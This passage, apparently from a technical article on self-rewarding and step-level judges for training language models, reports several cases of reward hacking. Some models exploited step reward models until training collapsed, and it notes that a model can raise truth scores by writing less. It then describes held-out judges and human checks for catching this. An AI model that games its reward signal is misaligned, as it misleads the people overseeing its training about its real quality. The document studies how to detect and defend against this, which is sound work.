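Self-rewarding training has the same problems with false alarms, and the judge is also likely to make the same mistakes as the writer because they are the same model. Later rounds can be harder to judge if the candidates become more alike, which is one possible explanation for the narrowing reward gap in Calibrated Self-Rewarding.

*CREAM* (2024) compares how the current model and its version from the previous round rank the same responses. The more the rankings disagree, the less strongly it trains on the resulting preferences. This can reduce the effect of unstable judgements, but not of mistakes that both versions make. If both wrongly rank the sentence about the umbrella above the one about the newspaper, their rankings agree, so *CREAM* does not weaken training on that preference.

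*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies self-judgement to individual steps. The model compares possible next steps in a mathematical solution and trains on the resulting preferences. Both candidates follow the same text, as in SENTINEL's sentence pairs, so the comparison is more focused than one between two complete answers. But the model must still recognise errors in steps it generated itself.

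In a related experiment, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a step model without labels, using the probabilities that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step. Judging several solutions together instead of separately raised the ProcessBench average from 37.2% to 48.4%. But the combined score could become very high when every solution got the same label, regardless of where the errors were, so the team had to add a correction.

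The trained model was still useful as a reward. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with it finished without signs of reward hacking, whereas a model of the same design trained on human step labels caused training to collapse in fewer than 50 iterations. With Qwen2.5-7B, training with either step model eventually led to reward hacking. The judge in these runs was separate from the model being trained, so the results don't show that a model can safely reward itself.

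### Checks before training

To estimate the judge's precision per step, people should check a sample of the steps it flags, along with a sample of those it accepts. With 200 flagged steps and a precision of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. The samples should come from the model to be trained, responding to its training prompts, because false-alarm rates can differ as much as they did between GSM8K and Omni-MATH. People should repeat the check during training because precision falls as hallucinations become rarer. It also helps to look at which true statements the judge rejects, since unrelated mistakes are less worrying than a judge that always rejects true statements about small objects in the background.

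**Agreement on pair order.** For a method that uses step scores only to rank responses, getting the order right matters more than getting every verdict right. Suppose the judge from the first example counts flagged sentences in two answers, one clean and one with a single hallucinated sentence. If ties are discarded and its errors are independent, it prefers the clean answer 95% of the time when both have 5 sentences, but only 80% when both have 20. In *RLAIF-V*, human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the pairs from the successful claim-based judge and 66.7% of those from the judge that barely reduced hallucination. These two figures don't establish a threshold, but agreement near the lower one should be a reason to improve the judge before training.

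The judge that supplies the rewards can't show whether the model has learned to exploit it. A held-out judge, preferably from a different model family, should also score the outputs throughout a short trial run. Its scores should not count as rewards. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the held-out judge's stall or fall, training should stop. The held-out judge should also measure how much correct content remains, because a model can score well on truth with both judges by writing less. Both judges may miss the same errors, so people still need to read some of the answers, especially those that gained the most reward.
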